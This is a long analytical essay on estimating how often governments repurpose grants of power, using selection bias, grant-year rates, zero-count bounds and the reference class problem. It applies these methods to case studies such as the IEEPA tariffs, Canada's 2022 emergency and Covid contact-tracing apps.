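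Suppose a country made 1,000 grants of power and officials repurposed 200 of them within ten years, so the true share is 20 percent. A researcher then compiles a list of grants from newspapers, court cases and academic articles. A repurposed grant has an 80 percent chance of appearing in these sources, and any other grant has a 10 percent chance. The list will contain about 160 repurposed grants and 80 others, so 67 percent of the grants on it are repurposed.

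If p is the true share, s1 the chance that a repurposed grant gets onto the list and s0 the chance that a quiet one does, the share on the list is

p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0).

The numerator is the repurposed grants on the list, and the denominator is all the grants on the list. With p = 0.2, s1 = 0.8 and s0 = 0.1, the fraction is 0.16 / 0.24, or 67 percent.

The true odds are one repurposed grant to four quiet ones. Repurposed grants are eight times as likely to be listed, so the odds on the list are eight times as high, or two to one, which is a share of 67 percent. The listing rates s1 and s0 affect this result only through their ratio. If the researcher had half as much time and found half as many grants of each kind, the share would still be 67 percent. If the list has only bad cases, like the campaigner's pamphlet, s0 is zero and the share is 100 percent whatever the true share is.

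We can also work backwards from the observed share to the true one, though nobody knows how much more likely repurposed identity systems are to attract attention than those that were not repurposed. The observed share of four in five is equivalent to odds of four to one. If repurposed systems were eight times as likely to attract attention, the true share would be 33 percent, and if they were thirty times as likely, it would be 12 percent.

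Drug regulators have the same problem, because doctors and patients send in reports when something goes wrong. Regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using the rate of these spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The solution is to start from a list that somebody compiled for another reason, such as every Act passed in a given year or the German catalogue of surveillance powers. The researcher draws grants from it at random and investigates each one equally thoroughly. This is tedious, but a random sample of 50 grants from the imaginary country would typically include about ten repurposed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 34 percent. The newspaper list of 240 grants gives a much narrower interval, 61 to 73 percent, but it doesn't contain the true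 rate.

### Rates over time

Even a perfectly drawn sample will mix old and new grants of power. For a hypothetical sample of twelve licensing laws, we would count the years each was in force until officials first repurposed it or, if they never have, until today.

| Laws | Record so far | Grant-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Repurposed after 2, 4 and 6 years | 12 |
| 3 | Quiet for 10 years | 30 |
| 6 | Quiet for 3 years, still running | 18 |
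| **12** | **3 repurposings** | **60** |

Three events in 60 grant-years is a rate of 0.05 a year. If λ is the yearly rate and T the number of years, the chance of at least one repurposing is

1 − exp(−λT).

The probability that a power goes T years without being repurposed is exp(−λT). At a rate of 0.05 per year, this is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, over ten years, so the chance of at least one repurposing is 39 percent. Raising 0.95 to the tenth power gives nearly the same result as exp(−0.5).

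Dividing the three repurposed laws by all twelve gives 25 percent, but that treats the six young laws as if they had already gone ten years without being repurposed. Leaving out the young laws gives three out of six, or 50 percent, but discards 18 grant-years in which no repurposing occurred. That figure would also be biased upwards if any of the three repurposed laws was itself recent. Counting grant-years uses the young laws' record so far and assumes nothing about what will happen to them later.

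The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. Uses of the Social Security number barely spread for 25 years, then multiplied once agencies had computers. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, avoids this assumption. It takes the repurposings in order and multiplies together the shares of laws under observation that get past each one. In the invented example, 11 of 12 laws get past the first repurposing. By year four, only five laws are still under observation, and four of them get past the second. Three of those four get past the third. Multiplying 11/12 by 4/5 and 3/4 gives 0.55, so the ten-year risk is 45 percent.

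The gap between 39 and 45 percent is far smaller than the uncertainty from having only three events. A 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.15, which corresponds to a ten-year risk of 10 to 77 percent.

### Repurposing that nobody discovers

Selection usually makes repurposing look too common and secrecy makes it look too rare, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. If the true share of powers that were repurposed is p, and coders discover only a fraction d of those cases, they will observe a share of p·d. Suppose they find five repurposings in a random sample of 50 powers, or 10 percent. If they discover half of all cases, the true share is 20 percent, and if they discover a quarter, it is 40 percent.

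Estimating d is hard because undiscovered cases don't appear in the data. One option is to compare powers whose targets must eventually be told with similar powers whose targets never find out. Another is to count the repurposings that coders missed, using old files once they become public. Discovery also takes time, so any dataset will undercount repurposings in its most recent years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough the methods for detecting it were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a regulator with a clean record. That record is very weak evidence if the regulator has held a power for only eighteen months and has never let an outsider see its files.

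### When the count is zero

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) applies a rule from the statistician Hanley to surgeons' common claim that a complication has never happened to their patients. If none of n patients had the complication, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

If each case has a probability p of going wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance that all n go right is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5 percent chance of a clean record is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3/n is a good approximation when n is above 30.

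| Grants checked, none repurposed | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. He thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique on the basis of one such study.

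The rule also works for rates over time, where the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of grant-years. If officials had repurposed none of the twelve licensing laws in 60 grant-years, the bound would be 0.05 a year, or a 39 percent chance of repurposing over ten years. Three repurposings in 60 grant-years would give the same rate as an estimate, so seeing none in that time can't rule that rate out.

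Secrecy raises the upper bound on the repurposing rate from about 3/n to about 3/(n·d), where n is the number of grants checked and d is the share of repurposings that coders would detect. If coders check 50 grants and find no repurposings, but would have detected only half of any that occurred, the bound is 12 percent instead of 6.

The bound also rises when researchers look for several kinds of event at once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a version of the rule for M kinds of event. For 95 percent confidence, the highest probability among the kinds that haven't yet appeared is at most ln(M/0.05)/n. With one kind this is the familiar 3/n. If a researcher checks 50 grants for ten kinds of repurposing, such as tax collection, immigration enforcement and favouring domestic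 firms, the bound for the kinds that never turned up is 10.6 percent. The researcher has to set M at ten even if six of the kinds turned up. Colombi and colleagues warn that the bound fails more often than it should if M counts only the four unseen kinds. They also derive tighter bounds that use the observed data.

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, however. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that figure, Casey had about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder. Using a best estimate of the rate, based on both the data and medical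 experts' knowledge of the test, her chance was about 5 percent, so the seemingly cautious upper bound had understated the danger to her.

A legislator who used the upper bound as the risk of repurposing would make a similar mistake. This would look cautious, but it could lead the legislator to reject a useful power whose likely risk was quite low, which is the inefficiency Volokh described. The best estimate is more useful for weighing the power's benefits against its risks, and the upper bound shows how much too low that estimate might be.

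### One case, many classes

Before using any of these formulas, somebody has to decide which grants to count. The English logician John Venn explained the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Anything has endless properties, so it belongs to endless classes. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

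The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named this the reference class problem, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", but narrowing a class makes its statistics less reliable. Suppose officials repurposed 40 of 200 assorted grants of power, including three of the eight that created licensing powers over a new technology. The rate for all 200 is 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 15 to 26 percent. The rate for the eight is 38 percent, with an interval of 9 to 76 percent. The narrow class is more relevant, but its interval includes the broad class's rate.

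Reichenbach's rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, a power to demand test results from technology firms could be grouped with other powers over dangerous technology or with other powers that fill government databases. If the two classes have different rates and no past grant belongs to both, we again face Venn's problem of choosing between them.

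Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of all the main theories of probability face the reference class problem. People often treat it as a flaw only in frequentism, which defines a probability as a share of some class. But it can also arise for subjectivists, who define probability as a person's degree of confidence. Someone can be 20 percent confident that a power will be repurposed without choosing a class. If a colleague says 60 percent, though, the two will probably argue about which past cases are similar, and so about which reference class to use.

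### Choosing a class like a model

The choice of reference class matters in court. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, since their normal risk is low. The defendant points out that she smokes, which suggests comparing her with other smokers. Both classes are plausible, so a jury's intuition is little help in choosing between them.

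Cheng proposes treating the choice of reference class as a choice between statistical models. For example, if students' marks tend to rise with hours of study, one can fit a straight line or a very wiggly curve to the data. The wiggly curve fits the existing students' marks better but predicts new students' marks worse, because it also fits the noise. An overly narrow reference class has the same defect. Statisticians use formulas that reward fit and penalise complexity, and Cheng thinks courts can use them to compare the classes the two sides propose.

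The best known of these formulas is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L).

Here k is the number of rates one estimates, L is the probability of the observed outcomes given those rates, and a lower score is better. In an invented set of 40 grants of power, officials repurposed eight of the 20 secret ones and four of the 20 open ones. Treating all 40 as one class, with a rate of 30 percent, gives a score of 50.87. Splitting them into two classes, with rates of 40 and 20 percent, gives 50.94, which is slightly worse. With 40 grants, then, even a doubling of the rate may not justify a split. If the counts had been ten and two, the split would have scored 44.7 and been clearly better than a single class.

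Cheng accepts that his method can't find the best possible reference class, because it only ranks the classes somebody has proposed. That is enough for a court with two opposing parties, but much less reassuring for a legislature, where everyone may have overlooked the most useful comparison.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, agrees that Cheng's approach is workable but prefers a simpler one. The analyst first finds out which features of a case are relevant, meaning that they carry some information about the outcome, and then uses the class of cases that share all of those features. In one American case, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips through JFK airport, and it used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George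 Washington Bridge, but nobody thought other toll collectors were a useful comparison.

This works if enough cases share all the relevant features. Otherwise, one has to combine broader classes that may give conflicting rates, and Franklin says this problem is unsolved.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains that the problem is easier to resolve when there are many predictions to make. Suppose two models predict which hospital patients will be readmitted, and their predictions differ for thousands of people. The hospital can check which of those people are readmitted and correct whichever model did worse. So the predictions of two equally well-supported models can't keep differing for a large share of patients. But this doesn't help with a single prediction, and a country that creates its first regulator of some kind has only one regulator to observe.

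### Forecasts and "reference class tennis"

Reference classes often work well despite the philosophical trouble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out, so they tend to underestimate costs and delays. Reference class forecasting corrects for this by finding similar past projects, looking at the spread of their outcomes and placing the new project within that spread. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned the theory into a practical method, which the UK Department for Transport published as official guidance in 2004, according to the encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting*.

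The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the method for problems like homework. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they usually did. Asking when they had finished previous essays would have given a much better forecast than asking about their plans. He objects to people who apply the method to unprecedented events and then refuse to hear other arguments.

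Yudkowsky's example was a dispute over whether AI that improves itself would suddenly transform the world. One commenter classed this idea with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the arrival of farming and industry, each of which had made growth much faster. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. Each class supported the forecast of the person who chose it, and Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". Hanson replied that he had engaged with plenty of other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He suggested comparing how well each side's concepts had worked in earlier uses.

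That suggestion is sensible, but Yudkowsky is right about the underlying problem. He thinks past cases can settle a forecast when the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other. That is true of essays but not of the origin of life, and power grants are somewhere in between. An opponent of a new regulator can compare it to surveillance laws, while a supporter can compare it to aviation inspectors, and both can produce a genuine percentage.

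### Fixing the class and matching on causes

The simplest protection against choosing a reference class to suit a conclusion is to define the class in writing before looking at the outcomes. Researchers should specify which countries, years and kinds of power count, how long each grant of power must have been in force, and which baseline the coders will use. They should also specify what they will do if too few grants qualify, because that is when they will be most tempted to add convenient ones. Researchers who already know the famous cases can't do this perfectly, but someone else can draw the sample, and coders can record each grant's features from documents written before any repurposing.

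The features to match on are those that plausibly cause repurposing or prevent it. Six are worth considering.

| Feature when the power is granted | Why it might change the rate | A case that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable data | Adopting existing records costs a new user little | Social Security number |
| Secrecy | People can't object to a use they don't know about | FBI searches of Section 702 data |
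| Broad wording | Officials can add uses without a new law | American delayed-notice warrants |
| Demand from other agencies | Somebody already wants access | Police searches of Eurodac |
| Emergency origin | Legislators have little time to set limits, and the power may outlast the emergency | British register of 1939 |
| Outside review | An independent person can refuse a new use or expose it | Magistrates' approval of British council surveillance |

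These are guesses from a few cases, and some of the evidence counts against them. British officials seem to have found no new use for the 1915 register, which also began in wartime. They also rarely cite the vague purpose of "economic well-being" when they obtain communications data.

Some of the features also affect which cases researchers can see. Suppose officials repurpose 10 percent of the powers that have outside review and 30 percent of those that don't. If reviewers expose 90 percent of the cases in the first group, but only 20 percent of the cases in the second group come to light, the observed rates will be 9 percent with review and 6 percent without it. A researcher who compared only the observed rates would wrongly conclude that review increases repurposing. Broad wording in a law also hides new uses if researchers compare those uses only with the legal text.

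Demand from other agencies is the easiest feature to code badly. If coders look for it in documents written after the power was granted, they will find it mostly in cases where another agency got access, so it will seem to predict repurposing almost perfectly. They should count only requests made before the power existed.

### Several classes at once

Kahneman advised using more than one reference class. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), he considered how to predict the success of a film by an established director, where the class could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. Kahneman deferred to Flyvbjerg as the expert, but thought he would recommend looking at the statistics for several classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has to think harder.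 *Multitudinous outside views*, written by a superforecaster, likewise answers the question of which class is correct by using several models.

A study of power grants should publish the rate for each reference class, along with its count and the reasons for including it. If the classes give 5, 12 and 40 percent, readers should see all three. An average of 19 percent would hide that the answer depends mostly on which comparison one finds convincing.

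Sometimes a decision needs one number all the same, and the most relevant class has hardly any cases. Partial pooling is a way to use a small class without trusting it completely. It starts from a broader class, which it represents with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Winkler and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b cases. If the small class then has k events in n cases, the new estimate is

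(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Suppose a random sample from a broad class had two repurposings in ten grants, which gives Beta(2, 8) and a starting estimate of 20 percent. The closest matches to the new power are five other grants, and officials repurposed none of them. The pooled estimate is (2 + 0) / (10 + 5), or 13 percent. On their own, the five grants would have given an estimate of zero with an upper bound of 45 percent. The pooled estimate is an average that gives two thirds of the weight to the broad class's 20 percent and one third to the small class's zero. Close matches get more weight as their number grows, so if there were 50 and officials had repurposed none, the estimate would fall to 3 percent.

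The method also gives a full probability distribution for the rate. After the five quiet grants, this distribution is Beta(2, 13), so there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below about 30 percent.

The choice of a and b still has a large effect when there are no events. Statisticians have several supposedly neutral priors for use without other information. After five grants without an event, Beta(1, 1) gives 14 percent, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 8 percent and Beta(0, 0) gives zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that these priors aren't neutral in such cases, and that it is better to use what one knows.

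The sum a + b sets how strongly the broad class counts. Beta(20, 80) also starts at 20 percent, but five quiet grants only bring it down to 19 percent. A large sum makes sense if different kinds of power have had similar rates, and a small one if their rates have varied a lot. With decent data on several classes, one can estimate that variation instead of guessing. Pooling doesn't fix a biased starting point, though. If the broad class had come from the newspaper list, where the rate was 67 percent, the same five quiet grants would have left an estimate of about 45 percent.

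### Are there enough cases to match?

A sceptic could accept every formula here and still object that there are far too few power grants to apply them. Six yes-or-no features produce 64 possible combinations, so a sample of 40 grants would leave at least 24 combinations empty. A common rule of thumb in regression is to have about ten events for each feature, so six features would need about 60 repurposings. If 20 percent of grants are repurposed, that means coding about 300 grants. The security powers and identity systems together total nine, and they are not a random sample.

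This is a valid objection to measuring the features' effects, because nobody can conclude from nine cases that secrecy doubles the risk or that outside review halves it.

But a feature can guide the choice of comparison even if nobody has measured its effect. The court in the Shonubi case could ignore toll collectors without running a regression. Most people would likewise see that a power that yields no data is a doubtful match for a fingerprint database. Franklin allows this kind of prior knowledge if others can challenge it, for instance through a committee of experts or cross-examination. Using every available grant instead of matching is also a choice of reference class, and often a poor one. Partial pooling limits the error from a bad match.

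In the invented example, someone who rejected the matching entirely would use the broad class's rate of 20 percent instead of 13 percent. That seven-point difference is much smaller than the 47-point gap between the true share and the share in the newspaper list, so a researcher with limited time should probably spend most of it on drawing a proper sample.

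## Financial and public-health powers as reference classes

An American president who uses emergency economic powers must declare a national emergency, publish the order and name the law behind it. These orders form a nearly complete list of uses, including routine ones that newspapers never reported. Presidents most often name the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American sanctions. There is no official list this good for public-health powers, but journalists compiled a list of Covid contact-tracing apps.

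### From enemy trade to tariffs

Congress wrote IEEPA because presidents had repurposed an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which controlled dealings with enemy countries during the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt cited the Act to close every American bank for four days. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, call his authority dubious, partly because most of the suspended transactions were domestic. Three days later, Congress approved the closure and extended the Act to any national emergency, in a bill the House debated for 38 minutes without copies of it. In 1968 the president used the Act to limit American companies' investment abroad, and the government later relied on it in court to defend a 10 percent import duty imposed in 1971.

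In 1977 Congress confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and wrote the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. IEEPA covers any "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to national security, foreign policy or the economy. That text is broad, but the House committee gave a much narrower public justification in its report on the bill, writing that emergencies are "rare and brief, and are not to be equated with normal ongoing problems".

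By that second baseline, the repurposing began in 1983. The committees had complained that President Ford used an old balance-of-payments emergency to keep export controls in force after the export law lapsed. President Reagan then did much the same thing under IEEPA, although a lapsed statute is hardly a foreign threat. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six emergencies called "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", declared between 1983 and 2001, the last of which is still in force.

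Presidents first used IEEPA against foreign governments, then against terrorists, drug traffickers, hackers and people associated with the International Criminal Court. A 2001 order on the Western Balkans left the word "foreign" out of its description of targets, so it could also apply to Americans. Coders should mostly record these as new target groups, since the sanctions still responded to events abroad.

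No president used IEEPA to impose tariffs until February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). That month, President Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, citing trade deficits. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that less than 0.1 percent of American fentanyl seizures were at the northern border, so the reason given for the Canadian tariffs looks weak. The April order described the trade deficits as "large and persistent", which is nearly the opposite of "rare and brief".

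On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The Act lets presidents "regulate" imports, and the majority found that regulating imports doesn't normally include taxing them. The same clause contains eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them lets a president raise revenue. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a tariff is an ordinary way to regulate imports. He added that Congress had passed IEEPA shortly after an appeals court upheld the 1971 duty under the same wording. The majority replied that one limited opinion from a specialised court hadn't settled what the phrase meant.

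The case is hard to code because the ruling depended on the means used, not the purpose. The statute's text did not authorize tariffs, but it does mention threats to the economy, so it is unclear whether the tariffs' purpose fell outside the text. Compared with the 1977 justification, the worldwide tariffs are a fairly clear repurposing. Justice Jackson also used Congress's justification as a baseline in a separate opinion, citing the committee reports as evidence that Congress meant to let presidents freeze and control foreign property.

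The reversal was quick for this subject. On the day of the ruling, Trump's order *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026) ended the duties imposed under nine earlier orders but left all nine underlying emergencies in force. By August the government had refunded $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026). But EY's *Presidential Proclamation imposing 10 percent duties, and other actions* (2026) reported that the administration also imposed new tariffs under the Trade Act of 1974. A coder should record a full reversal for IEEPA, although the change for importers may have been smaller.

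Congress could have acted sooner, because the National Emergencies Act requires it to consider every six months whether to end an emergency. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigned against the tariffs, says in *Congress Should End the US-Canada Trade Emergency* that the House repeatedly changed its rules in 2025 to avoid this requirement. Casey and colleagues found that, up to January 2024, no emergency under the Act had ended without the president's agreement.

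### What share of the emergencies?

An updated count by Casey and colleagues puts the number of emergencies declared under IEEPA by 1 September 2025 at 77, of which 46 were still in force. The Brennan Center lists two more by June 2026, for a total of 79. Of the nine tariff orders, six declared new emergencies and three added tariffs to older ones concerning Venezuela, Russia and Iran. Tariff orders therefore involved 9 of the 79 emergencies, or 11 percent.

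Adding the six export-control emergencies gives 15 of 79, or 19 percent. If an emergency must also be brief to meet the baseline, most probably don't meet it. The average emergency under IEEPA has lasted more than nine years, and those declared in the 2000s have averaged 15 years. President Carter declared the first in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis, and it is still in force.

A confidence interval for the 11 percent would run from about 5 to 21 percent, but it would be misleading because one administration made all nine decisions in about a year, which makes them closer to one event than to nine independent ones.

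A record with no repurposing can be badly misleading. By the end of 2024, presidents had declared about 70 emergencies under IEEPA, none of them to impose tariffs. The rule of three would have put the chance of tariffs in the next emergency at no more than about 4 percent. In 2025, Trump declared five new emergencies to impose tariffs. The rule assumes that the probability is the same in every case, but a president with a different view of the law changed that probability.

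Emergencies declared outside IEEPA have a similar history. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, found that all five such emergencies before 2019 followed sudden events, such as the 11 September attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared one to get money for a border wall, which Goitein describes as a break with a tradition of self-restraint. The denominator is small and also uncertain. For the years before 2019, Casey and colleagues list six such emergencies and the Brennan Center identifies four.

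The number of emergencies doesn't measure the number of repurposings, either. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* counted 13 declarations in Trump's first term, 11 in President Biden's single term, and eight so far in Trump's second. The use of emergency powers changed more than these totals did. Lawfare describes emergency powers outside IEEPA as having become a routine tool of Trump's domestic policy.

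### A frozen bank, payment records and protesters

When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the bank's assets in Britain, where hundreds of thousands of people had savings with its online arm, Icesave. Tens of thousands of Icelanders signed a petition in protest, saying that they weren't terrorists.

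The power was not limited to terrorists, however. It lets the Treasury freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident is likely to harm the British economy. The Landsbanki freeze therefore fits the text of the law, but it counts as repurposing when measured against the public justification, because ministers had presented the bill as a response to the 11 September attacks. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009. It seems to have used the power against only one other set of targets, the two men whom a public inquiry found to have murdered the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko. That gives a complete count of one repurposing in two uses, but two uses are too few to show much about how often such powers are repurposed.

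By contrast, after September 2001 the US Treasury relied on IEEPA's power to "investigate" transfers when it demanded international payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT had collected the data to move money, so counter-terrorism was a new use for it. But the Treasury was using its power for the terrorism emergency President Bush had declared in 2001, so the power itself wasn't repurposed by either baseline.

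A 2010 agreement with the European Union limited the searches to terrorism and let European overseers check them. No public evidence shows the Treasury using the records to pursue ordinary tax evaders, which would have been an obvious next step. That is mildly encouraging for the years since 2010, but it is much weaker evidence about the programme's first five years, when hardly anyone outside it knew it existed.

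Canada's case is harder to code. In February 2022, protesters against Covid rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings with lorries. The government used the Emergencies Act of 1988 for the first time and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

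A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. A Federal Court judge ruled in 2024 that it hadn't, and an appeal court agreed in January 2026. A coder who follows the courts should record the use as outside the Act's text. It is less clear whether the use also fell outside the Act's public justification, because Parliament intended the Act to cover some kinds of public disorder.

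### What rate do the financial powers support?

The table below shows the times to first repurposing for the four laws. The text column includes uses that went beyond either the purposes or the tools the law permitted.

| Law | Outside the text | Outside the public justification |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act, 1917 | Probably 1933, after 15 years | 1933, after 15 years |
| IEEPA, 1977 | 2025, after 47 years | 1983, after 6 years |
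| British freezing power, 2001 | None in 25 years | 2008, after 7 years |
| Canadian Emergencies Act, 1988 | 2022, after 34 years | Unclear; counted as none in 38 years |

Measured against the text, three repurposings occurred in 121 grant-years. This rate of 0.025 a year implies a 22 percent chance of repurposing over ten years, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 52 percent. Measured against the justification, three occurred in 66 grant-years, which implies a 37 percent chance over ten years, with an interval of 9 to 74 percent.

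Both estimates are probably too high because these four laws are famous cases, and the intervals don't account for that. The two American laws also aren't independent, because Congress copied much of the second from the first.

A proper sample looks feasible. Casey and colleagues counted 117 American emergency statutes in January 2024, including IEEPA, and a researcher could draw 30 at random and check each. For other countries, Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) introduced a dataset of the formal emergency rules in all democracies from 1800 to 2012. The dataset would supply the grants of power, but someone would still have to find out how governments used them. Until that work is done, the financial class supports little more than a guess that repurposing within ten years is common enough to matter but not the normal outcome.

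### Contact-tracing apps

MIT Technology Review's Covid Tracing Tracker is the obvious denominator for Covid apps. It began with 25 national apps and similar systems in May 2020 and grew to about fifty. Its journalists asked the same questions about each one, including whether any rule limited what the authorities could do with the data. They added apps when governments launched them rather than when something went wrong, so the list has much less of the bias found in collections of scandals.

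Singapore's TraceTogether is the best-known case of repurposing on the list. Officials promised to use its data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, a minister answering a question in Parliament said the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code. The government then disclosed that the police had already done so in a murder case. A month later, Parliament passed a law allowing the police to obtain the data only when investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and terrorism.

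That law is a partial reversal because it narrowed what the police could legally do, but it also made permanent a use of the data that ministers had promised wouldn't happen at all. The police had acted within the general wording of their legal powers but outside the purpose the government had given the public. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

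In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, China, repurposed a public-health power to control a protest. They turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest about frozen deposits. The codes were supposed to show infection risk. The city later punished five officials. A search limited to police uses would miss this case.

Two of about fifty systems are known to have been repurposed, a rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 14 percent. If only half of all cases came to light, the best estimate is 8 percent. Most of the systems lasted two or three years, so neither figure is a ten-year rate.

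Germany's Luca app and the Australian check-in systems shouldn't be added to the numerator, because they recorded visits to restaurants and other venues, while the tracker mainly covered national tracing apps. Nobody seems to have a complete list of check-in systems, so these cases have no denominator.

Public-health powers are also useful because they show that a legal ban doesn't always prevent repurposing when officials have a way to get the data. In late 2021, a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors persuaded the local health office to pull the details of 21 possible witnesses from the Luca contact-tracing app, although German law banned using such data for anything except infection control. That use of the data was repurposing against both baselines, and the prosecutors later apologised.

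Police in Western Australia used check-in records in two investigations, one into the murder of a motorcycle gang leader. The state government asked them to stop, but they refused because the law allowed it, and in June 2021 the state parliament banned the practice. Australia's national tracing app, COVIDSafe, had a ban from its first weeks, with up to five years in prison for misuse, and there is no known case of police using its data. This comparison is only weak evidence for early bans, because COVIDSafe recorded few useful encounters and police had less reason to want its data.

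In March 2020, Israel's government repurposed a security power for public health. It let the Shin Bet security service use a phone-tracking tool, developed against terrorism, to find people who had been near Covid patients. The Supreme Court soon required legislation for the tracking, and later restricted it mostly to patients who wouldn't cooperate with investigators. This case belongs in the security class because the power was originally a security power. Counting it as a health case would inflate the repurposing rate for health powers.

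### Old health laws with new uses

Two American cases rest on neighbouring sections of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. One section, usually called Title 42 after its place in the federal code, lets health officials keep out a disease by barring people from entering the country. From March 2020 the government used it to expel migrants at the border, usually without letting them ask for asylum. It carried out about 2.8 million expulsions before the policy ended in May 2023. The number of people expelled was lower, because many tried to cross more than once.

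At the start, the stated purpose matched the text, though critics doubted it was the real one. That purpose became much harder to defend in April 2022, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the expulsions were no longer necessary. A group of states sued to keep them going, largely because they feared more migrants would arrive. In December 2022, Justice Gorsuch wrote that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." A coder could reasonably record "disputed" for the text and "yes, by 2022" for the public justification.

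The other section lets the CDC take measures against the spread of disease between states. In September 2020 the CDC used it to ban many evictions, reasoning that evicted tenants would move into crowded homes and infect people. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in August 2021. It noted that the section gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and that nobody had used the power to ban evictions before.

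As with the tariffs, the objection was mainly to the tool. The CDC still gave infection control as its reason, so this is a much weaker case of repurposing than the expulsions after April 2022.

| Case | Against the text | Against the public justification | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | No: general police powers applied | Yes | Narrowed 2021; closed 2023 |
| Luca, Germany | Yes | Yes | Prosecutors apologised |
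| Check-in records, Western Australia | No | Yes | Banned 2021 |
| Title 42 expulsions, United States | Disputed | Yes, by 2022 | Ended 2023 |
| Eviction ban, United States | Outside the permitted tools | Unclear | Blocked 2021 |
| Phone tracking, Israel | Unclear | Yes: security to health | Restricted by court |

Grant-years are a poor measure of exposure for these two sections. They had been law for 76 years by 2020, but a health power has few chances to be repurposed when there is no epidemic. The number of health emergencies is a better denominator, but the Brennan Center's list of national emergencies has only two for disease, H1N1 flu in 2009 and Covid in 2020. The first, which apparently nobody ever renewed or formally ended, led to no well-known repurposing. The second led to at least one. One repurposing in two emergencies is consistent with almost any rate, so these legal powers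 can't support a useful estimate. The apps support a low estimate, though for systems that mostly lasted only a few years.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

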